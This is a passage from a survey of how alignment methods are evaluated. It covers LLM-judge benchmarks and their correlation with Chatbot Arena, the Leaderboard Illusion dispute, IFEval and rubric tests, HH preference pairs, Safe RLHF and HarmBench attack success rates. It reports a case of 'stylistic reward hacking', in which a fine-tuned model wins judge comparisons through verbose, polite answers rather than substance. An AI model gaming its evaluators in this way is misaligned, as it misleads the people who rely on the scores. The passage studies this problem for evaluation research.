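| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.069 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 | 34 | 21 | 19 |

MT-Bench's low agreement score comes mainly from its wide confidence intervals. AlpacaEval puts fewer pairs in the wrong order but has a worse Brier score, because it assigned higher probabilities to its wrong predictions.

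The same length-controlled win rate had a correlation of 0.98 over the 38 models that Dubois and colleagues used. It did much worse in a later comparison, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), which covers 23 models and uses Chatbot Arena's April 2025 ranking.

| Comparison and reference ranking | Models | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
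|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, overall | 38 | 0.98 | – |
| Li and colleagues, English | 20 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Li and colleagues, hard English prompts, adjusted for style | 20 | 0.881 | 0.949 |
| Liu and colleagues, overall | 23 | 0.815 | 0.936 |
| Liu and colleagues, overall, adjusted for style | 23 | 0.746 | 0.905 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlations fell because stronger models are harder to rank. But some of AlpacaEval's errors involve models that are far apart in human rankings. It gives Gemma 2 9B a length-controlled win rate of 44.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 39.2%, although the style-adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking puts Gemma 74th and Llama 22nd. The judge must favor something in Gemma's answers that voters value less.

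Length control had raised the correlation in 2024, but in this comparison it slightly lowered the correlation with the style-adjusted ranking, from 0.761 to 0.746. Style control likewise lowered Arena-Hard's correlation from 0.905 to 0.882. With only 23 models, such small changes could be due to chance.

A published correlation also applies only to a particular judge and set of prompts. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo as Arena-Hard's judge, the correlation fell from 0.932 to 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and rose to 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another test, Arena-Hard's selected prompts gave a correlation of 0.947, while two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts gave 0.647 and 0.725. A paper that uses a different judge therefore can't rely on the published correlation.

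### Where the 98.6% comes from

The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper states that the benchmark has a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. Other papers, including *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which is otherwise critical of Chatbot Arena, repeat this figure without further explanation.

Li and colleagues calculated the figure using only votes on hard English prompts, and adjusted both the votes and Arena-Hard's scores for length and formatting. Without these style adjustments, the correlation with the hard-prompt ranking was 0.967. With all English prompts, it was the 0.932 shown above. The paper also reports 98.6% as an agreement-with-confidence score, both with and without the style adjustments, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

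Comparing scores on hard prompts with human votes on hard prompts is reasonable, since a coding-heavy benchmark can't be expected to predict votes on poems. But the 98.6% doesn't apply to Arena-Hard scores without style control, which are what most papers report. The closest later equivalent to the 98.6% is the 0.882 that Liu and colleagues found for style-controlled scores, although their reference ranking covered all kinds of prompts.

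### How the spread of models affects the correlation

A benchmark can correlate highly with human rankings without being able to rank similar models at all. Suppose 20 models fall into four tiers of five, and a benchmark always gets the tiers right but orders the models within each tier at random. Its expected Spearman correlation is 0.94, which is higher than any of the three benchmarks' correlations with the English ranking.

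With such a wide spread, many tests of general ability should correlate well with Chatbot Arena, whether or not they measure what people like. IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow formatting instructions, had a correlation of 0.919 in the style-adjusted comparison by Liu and colleagues. Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.905 and AlpacaEval's was 0.746.

Agreement between two automated benchmarks is even weaker evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that whether two benchmarks both use a language model as judge is a better predictor of similar results than whether they are meant to test the same concept. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 both use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which may partly explain why they agree.

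### Does the agreement hold for similar models?

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether benchmarks can rank models that are close in quality. They used 18 models and 12 judges, and calculated Kendall's tau only for pairs with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. They excluded pairs that the human votes didn't clearly separate, so a wrong order could not be blamed on too few votes.

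Agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and prompts as the models' ratings got closer. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 0.25 when the ratings differed by about 40 points, a gap at which voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Over all pairs, tau was about 0.75 in the simplest set-up, so about 87% of pairs were in the right order. A fall to 0.50 would leave 75% in the right order, compared with 50% from guessing.

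These 18 models still came from different companies or generations. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a methods paper by starting every method from the same model, LLaMA 7B. They trained one set of models on preferences from simulated annotators, which were language models with various prompts, and another set on human preferences. Simulated annotators then evaluated the first set and crowd-workers the second, both against text-davinci-003.

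| Method | Win rate in simulation | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by a reward model | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration, which trains on such chosen answers | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
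| Further fine-tuning on preferred answers only | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The headline correlation of 0.98 includes outside models such as GPT-4. Without them it is 0.94, which is the correlation between two rankings of six models that differ by one swap between neighbors. This is evidence that simulated judges can rank training methods on a single base model, but there were only six entries, and the human win rates were up to 17 points apart.

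The swap involves the two models with only supervised fine-tuning. Neither was trained on preference data, so both columns describe the same two models. The simulated annotators preferred the one trained on more examples by 2.5 points, and people preferred the other by 3.6 points. Each win rate has a margin of about 1.7 points, so the reversal may be noise, but gaps between competing alignment methods are often about this size. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, but people did not evaluate DPO.

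A correct ranking of methods also didn't guarantee that a particular model was better. When people evaluated the best PPO model trained on simulated preferences, it won 43% of comparisons, while the fine-tuned model it started from won 44%. The simulated annotators had put PPO ten points ahead. When a single GPT-4 prompt replaced the pool of simulated annotators for both training and evaluation, the best-of-1,024 method looked much better than PPO, the opposite of what people found. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also normally use a single judge.

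*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) also suggests that closely related models are hard to compare. Judges agreed with one another less on two sizes of Qwen3 than on any other pair of models it tested.

### Who votes on Chatbot Arena, and on what?

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 140,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from April to July 2025, slightly more than half of them in English. About 26% of the prompts involved coding, 7% math and 12% creative writing. The main part of Arena-Hard v2.0 contains only coding and math prompts, so it covers at most a third of what voters ask.

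LMArena's human ranking for hard prompts also depends partly on a model's classifications, because LMArena uses a language model to classify prompts as hard. It checked its classifiers against four stronger models, counting a prompt as hard if at least two of them labeled it hard. The old classifier, Llama 3 70B, found only 49% of the hard prompts, and its replacement, DeepSeek V3, found 60%.

Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then take over, usually with the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds, and one conversation produced 118 votes. Including the later-round votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answers also came from Gemini, so a model's rating depends partly on which model wrote the earlier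 answers.

Voters and judges both tend to prefer longer answers, but this shared bias explains little of Arena-Hard's agreement with human rankings. When Li and colleagues scored the models with a rule that always picks the longer answer, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with Arena-Hard's. Other aspects of style may matter more. Gemini 1.5 models did better on Chatbot Arena than on *LiveBench* (2024), a test with checkable answers, and the paper suggests this may be because people like the models' style.

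### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Chatbot Arena of favoring large companies. The researchers came from Cohere, which competes on the site, and from several universities and a nonprofit lab. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could keep the scores of unreleased variants secret.

If a company tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because the winner was probably also lucky. *The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrates this with two submitted copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, but this doesn't answer the objection. A company that can choose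 the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in.

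LMArena and the researchers disagree partly because LMArena's estimate covers only luck, while the simulation also includes real differences between variants. LMArena thinks it is good for companies to use the site to find their best model. That argument is weaker if only some companies know about the option, and the researchers found no private models from academic labs. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can use it.

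Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, criticized LMArena's first reply on social media for ignoring the selective publication of scores. LMArena's longer response includes a partial remedy. If a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

LMArena and the paper disagree less about data than they appear to. LMArena objected to a claim that open models account for only 8.8% of the site's data and gave its own figure of 40.9%. But the paper gives separate figures for fully open-source models (8.9%) and models with downloadable weights (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%.

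The researchers' fine-tuning experiment matters more for comparing alignment methods. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, keeping the total amount of data fixed, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena rightly objected that this doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena itself, but it does show that Arena-Hard scores depend heavily on whether the training data resembles the benchmark's prompts.

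Errors of 10 or even 50 points on Chatbot Arena would change the order of close competitors but have little effect on a correlation across widely different models. The dispute therefore barely weakens the claim that automated benchmarks can tell strong models from weak ones, but it does make the site a poor reference for small differences. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B, which had performed about equally well in Cohere's own tests, scored 1059 and 1097, and their confidence intervals still overlap.

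### Ranking models by how well they judge

In November 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed AlignEval, a benchmark that tests how well a model judges other models' answers, without evaluating the model's own. Their theory is that models that write good answers are also good at judging them.

To test the theory, they had 15 models answer the prompts from Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a baseline's in both orders. The 15 models then judged the same pairs. The models' rankings as writers and as judges had a correlation of 0.971. On AlpacaEval's prompts, which are more open-ended, it was 0.839. These figures exclude the comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order changed, which were more than half of the total. With all comparisons included, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.743.

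AlignEval consists of 2,671 of these pairs, with labels from either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model's score is its agreement with the labels, corrected for chance. Once the labels exist, testing a new model requires no judge, so it costs less than testing on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

AlignEval's ranking of 23 models had a correlation with the style-adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking of 0.856 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 using Claude's, which is better than AlpacaEval and a little worse than Arena-Hard. Averaging each model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946 for both sets of labels. Arena-Hard combined with IFEval did equally well.

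The labels raise some familiar problems. The version that uses GPT-4o's labels ranks an earlier GPT-4o second, and the version that uses Claude's labels ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Liu and colleagues also warn that training a model specifically as a judge could raise its score without improving its answers.

AlignEval seems poorly suited to comparing alignment methods, because DPO and similar methods train a model to write better answers, and the study did not test whether that also makes it a better judge. Small models may also be too weak at judging for the test to work. With GPT-4o's labels, Llama 3 8B, a common starting point in methods papers, scored only 6.4 out of 100, where zero is chance.

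The judge that is most accurate on single comparisons is not necessarily the best one for ranking models in a benchmark. Gao and colleagues ranked their 12 judges by accuracy on single comparisons and by how well the resulting model rankings matched human ones, and the two orders differed considerably. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which covers 54 judges, warns that a high correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee agreement with them. For example, a judge that grades every answer two points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never agrees with them. That judge would be fine for ranking models, but its scores could not be used to decide whether an answer was good enough.

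## Do the scores track correctness and instruction following?

A benchmark that predicted human votes perfectly would still not show that a model's answers are correct, because voters often can't check them. Yet papers on alignment methods cite judged benchmarks as evidence of better accuracy, reasoning or instruction following. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) lists ten papers from 2024 on improving assistants, seven of which relied only on model judges in their main text. It also compares model judges' scores with results on tests that have answer keys.

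### Eight strong models on four leaderboards

They first correlated eight leading models' scores on Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and two leaderboards whose questions have known answers, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM. LiveBench's makers keep updating its questions so that models can't have memorized them.

| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
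| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The correlations in the table are weak but positive, so the abstract overstates the result when it says that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only eight models. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.30 to 0.89, and for 0.81 from about 0.25 to 0.96, so the two could easily be equal. Human votes don't match the answer keys especially well either, so some of the mismatch reflects human preferences rather than judge errors.

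The result is different for a larger set of models. Liu and colleagues list the scores of 23 models on Arena-Hard and on IFEval, a program-checked test of instruction following. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.83 across all 23 models, but only 0.10 among the eight that rank highest on Chatbot Arena. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranks first of the 23 on IFEval and eleventh on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones, but among strong models a good score on one barely predicts a good score on the other.

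### Does style decide the verdict?

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's judge prompt to find out what judges reward. The new prompt had the judge compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The tested models were mostly fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, plus several GPT models and OPT-125M, a tiny older model. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion matched their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

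| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

One fine-tuned 8B model ranked above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" and call this stylistic reward hacking.

The correlations don't show that style caused the verdicts, because the same judge gave both ratings in the same reply. People who like a thing overall tend to rate each of its features highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge that preferred an answer because it was correct might likewise have rated its style highly.

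The judge prompt makes this explanation more likely. It defined good style as varied and creative, and under its instructions the judge was supposed to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. But the paper's sample answer from the top-scoring model opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists, and ends by wishing the user good luck. A judge that applied the definition should have given such answers poor marks for style, so the style rating was probably closer to a measure of general approval.

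### Wrong facts and rude answers

Editing the answers is a better test because it changes only one thing. Feuer and colleagues made four altered sets of the top-scoring model's answers. For one set, they changed an important fact in every answer by hand. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers for the other three sets and also served as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Share of the Arena-Hard score lost |
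|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Much shorter text | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A 13% loss would lower a score of 40 to about 35, a small penalty for a model that gets something important wrong in every answer. This fits the results on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o often failed to spot the wrong answer in a pair.

The comparison with sarcasm is less informative, because the edits differ so much in size. In the sample, the wrong version changes one bullet point in an answer of several hundred words, so that it recommends *not* normalizing some data. For the sarcastic version, GPT-4o-mini was told to make the whole text "as cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" and to try to annoy the reader. Most people would reject that answer too. The shortened answers lost content as well as words, because the instructions were to remove helpful tips and code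 comments.

Surface changes to an answer don't always raise the score a judge gives it. When Feuer and colleagues appended real references to a model's answers, the model's score fell by 49%, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

### What DPO changed on SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style) from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. They sorted its 152,380 items into three groups that stand for the three aims of Askell and colleagues: world knowledge for honesty, instruction following for helpfulness, and safety for harmlessness. One model counts as better aligned than another only if it does better on all three.

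The safety group has 129,090 items, world knowledge 22,550 and instruction following 740. The safety score is therefore precise to about 0.3 points, but the instruction-following score only to about 3.5.

The next table shows three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO training on the same preference data.

| Fine-tuning dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
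|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

With Magpie, DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, while the world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. World knowledge scores fell in all three cases, each time by more than sampling error would explain. None of the changes in instruction following is distinguishable from zero.

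DPO isn't meant to teach facts, so the table doesn't prove that Arena-Hard was wrong. The answers may have become clearer and more complete while the model got slightly worse at exam questions. The result is compatible with the claim that people would prefer the new answers, but it undermines the use of a higher Arena-Hard score as evidence of better accuracy.

The paper's appendix comes closer to what a methods paper does. It compares five preference optimization methods applied to the UltraChat model.

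| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 |

Arena-Hard ranks the five methods in nearly the opposite order to the other two tests, with a rank correlation of −0.9 with each. A researcher who looked only at Arena-Hard would choose IPO, which comes last on both other tests. The comparison covers only five methods, however, and the differences in instruction following are within the margin of error. The paper also gives two Arena-Hard scores for the untreated UltraChat model, 4.4 here and 9.2 in the previous table, so small differences may not be reliable. But ORPO leads every other method in world knowledge by at least 1.5 points, which is larger than sampling error.

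Supervised fine-tuning produced a similar mismatch. Models trained on larger datasets scored higher on all three parts of SOS-Bench, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this trend. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the amount and variety of training data matter more than careful selection.

### Problems with the answer-key tests

A benchmark with an answer key can still be invalid. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in the tasks and scoring of benchmarks of all kinds, and the SOS-Bench study has examples of its own. One fine-tuned Mistral model scored 14.1, 11.8 or 3.8 on LiveBench depending on the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's and the assistant's messages begin. These differences are far larger than the change DPO made to world knowledge. The effect should mostly cancel out if the template stays the same before and after training, though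 DPO could also change how well a model handles a given template.

The link between world knowledge and honesty is the weakest part of the design. Feuer and colleagues concede that honesty involves more than knowledge. Their world-knowledge group also includes math, coding and reasoning, and more than half of its items come from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU-Pro. On such exams, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will usually outscore one that admits it doesn't know, although the second is more honest by Askell and colleagues' definition. The drop after DPO means that the models gave fewer correct answers, which doesn't make them less honest.

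### Do judges follow their own rubric?

If a judge rates five criteria and then gives an overall verdict, the ratings should explain the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard with four judges and nearly the same five-criteria prompt. They fitted a linear formula to the individual verdicts:

overall verdict = constant + sum over the criteria of (weight × rating) + error

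A version of the formula with squares and products of the ratings explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation in verdicts. The table shows how much of the variation neither formula could explain.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
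| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric, but some of it has other causes. Their prompt tells the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the task. A judge that did this perfectly would use different weights for a poem and a proof, and a formula with one set of weights couldn't reproduce its verdicts. In two of the set-ups, the software also couldn't extract 13% and 17% of DeepSeek's ratings and recorded them as "no preference". These four judges are weaker than the ones Arena-Hard normally uses, so the figures may be weak evidence about those judges.

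The same study supports the halo explanation for the earlier result on style. Ratings for most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished correctness, completeness and style. Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores a lot but barely changed the models' ranking, so the halo doesn't come only from requesting all the ratings in one reply.

Feuer and colleagues also criticize how Arena-Hard converts verdicts into model scores. They argue that the conversion hides the judge's uncertainty and makes rankings look more reliable than they are. The five criteria explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall scores before the conversion and 99.8% after it. This helps explain the near-perfect correlation for style in the first study, which also used scores for whole models.

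That criticism is only partly fair, because combining 500 prompts is supposed to remove noise. The 99.8% is also less impressive than it looks. If each model counts once, the formula had only about a dozen scores to fit, and the version with squares and products has 21 coefficients, enough to fit any dozen scores perfectly. The high correlations between criteria are a more serious problem for measuring correctness, because a judge's "correctness" rating is not separate evidence that an answer is correct if it mostly repeats the judge's overall impression.

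### IFEval: instructions that a program can check

Some instructions are precise enough to check without a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 25 types of such instructions, such as writing at least a given number of words, using a keyword three times, avoiding commas or replying in the JSON data format. They combined these with ordinary requests to make the 541 prompts of IFEval. They used a language model to help remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand.

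IFEval has two main scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second.

Even simple rules can fail on harmless variations. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text match rejects it. IFEval therefore adds a loose score, which also checks versions of the answer with formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This allows for openings such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept an answer that meets the word limit only without its first line.

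IFEval's program doesn't check whether an answer is right. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a short answer would pass even if it gave the wrong name or was about something else. A high IFEval score shows that a model can follow rules about form, which is a narrow part of what people mean by following instructions.

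### Newer program-checked tests

By 2025, leading models scored close to the maximum on IFEval, with GPT-5 at 95.9%. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores hold up when the prompt changes slightly. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has ten closely related prompts for each IFEval prompt. Some rephrase the request, some add a requirement that isn't scored, and some change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes all ten.

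GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% on this measure, to about 78%, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell by 61.8%. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence of unreliability, but some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass ten tests instead of one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its score was higher than that, so its failures must be concentrated in certain groups of prompts. The changes in ranking are more informative. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval but 7th on the stricter measure, so models with similar IFEval scores can differ in how dependable they are.

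Models may also have learned IFEval's 25 instruction types in particular. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which tests for this with 58 types of constraint that models are unlikely to have practiced, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. If a methods paper reports a gain on IFEval alone, the gain could therefore come from training data that happens to contain the same kinds of instructions. According to the paper, some of IFBench's own constraints seem unnatural or contrived, and many real instructions are not easy to check.

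Another successor, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), tests instructions that go against the habits a model picked up in training. A further one, VIFBench, from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), has 820 writing tasks with two to ten constraints each.

Some papers on new methods now combine several of these tests. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench. FollowBench is an older test that also covers things like style and situation. A program can't check those, so the test needs a judge, which in this paper is GPT-4o-mini.

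### Rubrics for everything else

Rubric-based tests still use a judge, but it answers narrower questions. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write 1,645 prompts, each with up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. The prompts cover complex single requests, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up an assistant. A judge, o3-mini, checks each criterion, and the tested model gets credit only if it meets them all. GPT-5 had the best average, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%.

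All-or-nothing scoring makes a small error rate look large. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the complex single requests, which have 7.4 criteria on average. If the criteria are independent, it met about 98% of them. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge, o3-mini, wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that answers met, a flawless model would score only about 86%.

Judges' accuracy on single criteria is therefore crucial, and *RubricEval* (2026) measures it with 3,486 examples. GPT-4o, a common judge in tests of instruction following, was right on only 56% of the hard examples. Judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they wrote out their reasoning. AdvancedIF already checks its criteria separately.

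Judges also differ in how readily they accept an answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as accurate or not. The design of the test rarely affected how often the judges were right, but a more detailed prompt lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching judges changed it by up to 56.1 points. Rubric scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

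Neither IFEval nor AdvancedIF measures factual correctness. AdvancedIF avoids prompts that also test factuality, so that a low score would point to a problem with following instructions. Rubrics written by experts can include facts. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each professional task and shows the judge examples that human experts have scored. This should help the judge catch errors it would otherwise miss, but every new task requires expert work.

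Rubrics also make scores somewhat less precise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, rather than using a language model as the judge, limits how finely judged benchmarks can separate models. Asking the judge which of two answers is better avoids that limit but doesn't show which requirements either answer failed to meet.

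## How are helpfulness and harmlessness measured together?

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain few harmful requests, so a high rank on them doesn't show that a method makes a model safer. Zheng and colleagues expected that a judge could also assess harmlessness if researchers changed its prompt. But changing the prompt helps little if the test has no requests likely to draw harmful responses, so researchers who want to measure both helpfulness and harmlessness mostly use other tests.

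### Held-out preference pairs

One such test comes from a dataset that Anthropic researchers released in 2022, usually called HH for "helpful and harmless". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes how they collected it. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance, read two answers and picked the more helpful one. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm and asked them to consider nothing else.

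The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. A trained model passes a test pair if it ranks the two answers as the crowdworker did. For a model trained with DPO, the ranking comes from an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × (log-probability of the answer after training − log-probability before training)

Here β is a constant from the DPO formula. If training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 5, the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward and the model passes. Yet the model has become less likely to write either answer, so its accuracy on these pairs doesn't show what it would write. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) followed Gemma 2 through training and found that the preferred answers did become much less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that also uses safety labels.

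A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which of the two goals a method has improved. Harmless pairs make up about 27% of the test set, according to the counts in *Elephant in the Room* (2024). A method that lost 8 points on them and gained 3 on the helpful pairs would have about the same overall accuracy as before.

Many of the harmless pairs are poor test items. *Elephant in the Room* discarded 1,023 of the 2,307 harmless test pairs, 903 of them as toxic, but only 96 of the 2,341 pairs in the main helpful test set. If both answers in a pair are toxic, picking the better one does not show that a model would avoid harm.

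Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, flagged 450 test pairs whose labels conflicted with those of similar pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. Gemini also rejected the labels of 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. If that rate held for the whole test set, a model with perfect judgment would score only about 82%, and a true gap of 5 points between two methods would appear as only 3.2 points. The real error rate is uncertain, because Gemini, Claude and Llama agreed on only 48% of the pairs, and all three confirmed only 38 errors.

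Wrong labels do the most damage when they consistently favor one kind of response. Song and colleagues found training pairs in which the crowdworker had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The same mistake in a test pair would lower the safer model's score.

### Separate scores for reward and cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking, the crowdworkers labeled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The procedure comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate labels for the two goals.

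Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Some of the disagreement over overall preferences therefore probably comes from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A cost above zero means that an answer is harmful. The language model then learned to maximize

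reward − λ × cost

The training algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above a set limit and lowers it once the cost falls below that limit, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changes during training.

GPT-4 and human raters compared the models' answers on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a common scale for Bradley-Terry strengths. The last column shows the win rate that each rating gap implies.

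| Goal | Raters | Gain over the starting model | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |

GPT-4's ratings nearly matched people's on harmlessness but showed a smaller gain in helpfulness. According to the crowdworkers' safety labels, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Some of the test prompts came from the same rounds of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harm) as the training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

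Later papers often save money by using a cost model to decide which answers are harmless. The one that Dai and colleagues built for evaluation classified 85.8% of answers correctly. If it misclassified harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, it would flag about 16% of the answers from a model whose true rate of harmful answers was 2.45%. Most of those flags would be false alarms, so the cost model is much better at separating safe models from dangerous ones than at comparing two fairly safe models.

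### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

A more direct test is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it fulfills. HarmBench, a widely used set from 2024, works this way, and the result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = 100 × harmful requests fulfilled / harmful requests sent

A classifier or a general language model judges whether an answer fulfills the request. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge to fail an answer that gives harmful help the user could act on, and to pass one that refuses, redirects the user or "stays too vague".

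Under this rule, a model can pass because it is incompetent. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran into this problem when they trained Llama 3.1 with DPO at a very low β. The quality of its answers collapsed, and they concluded that its attack success rate no longer measured safety.
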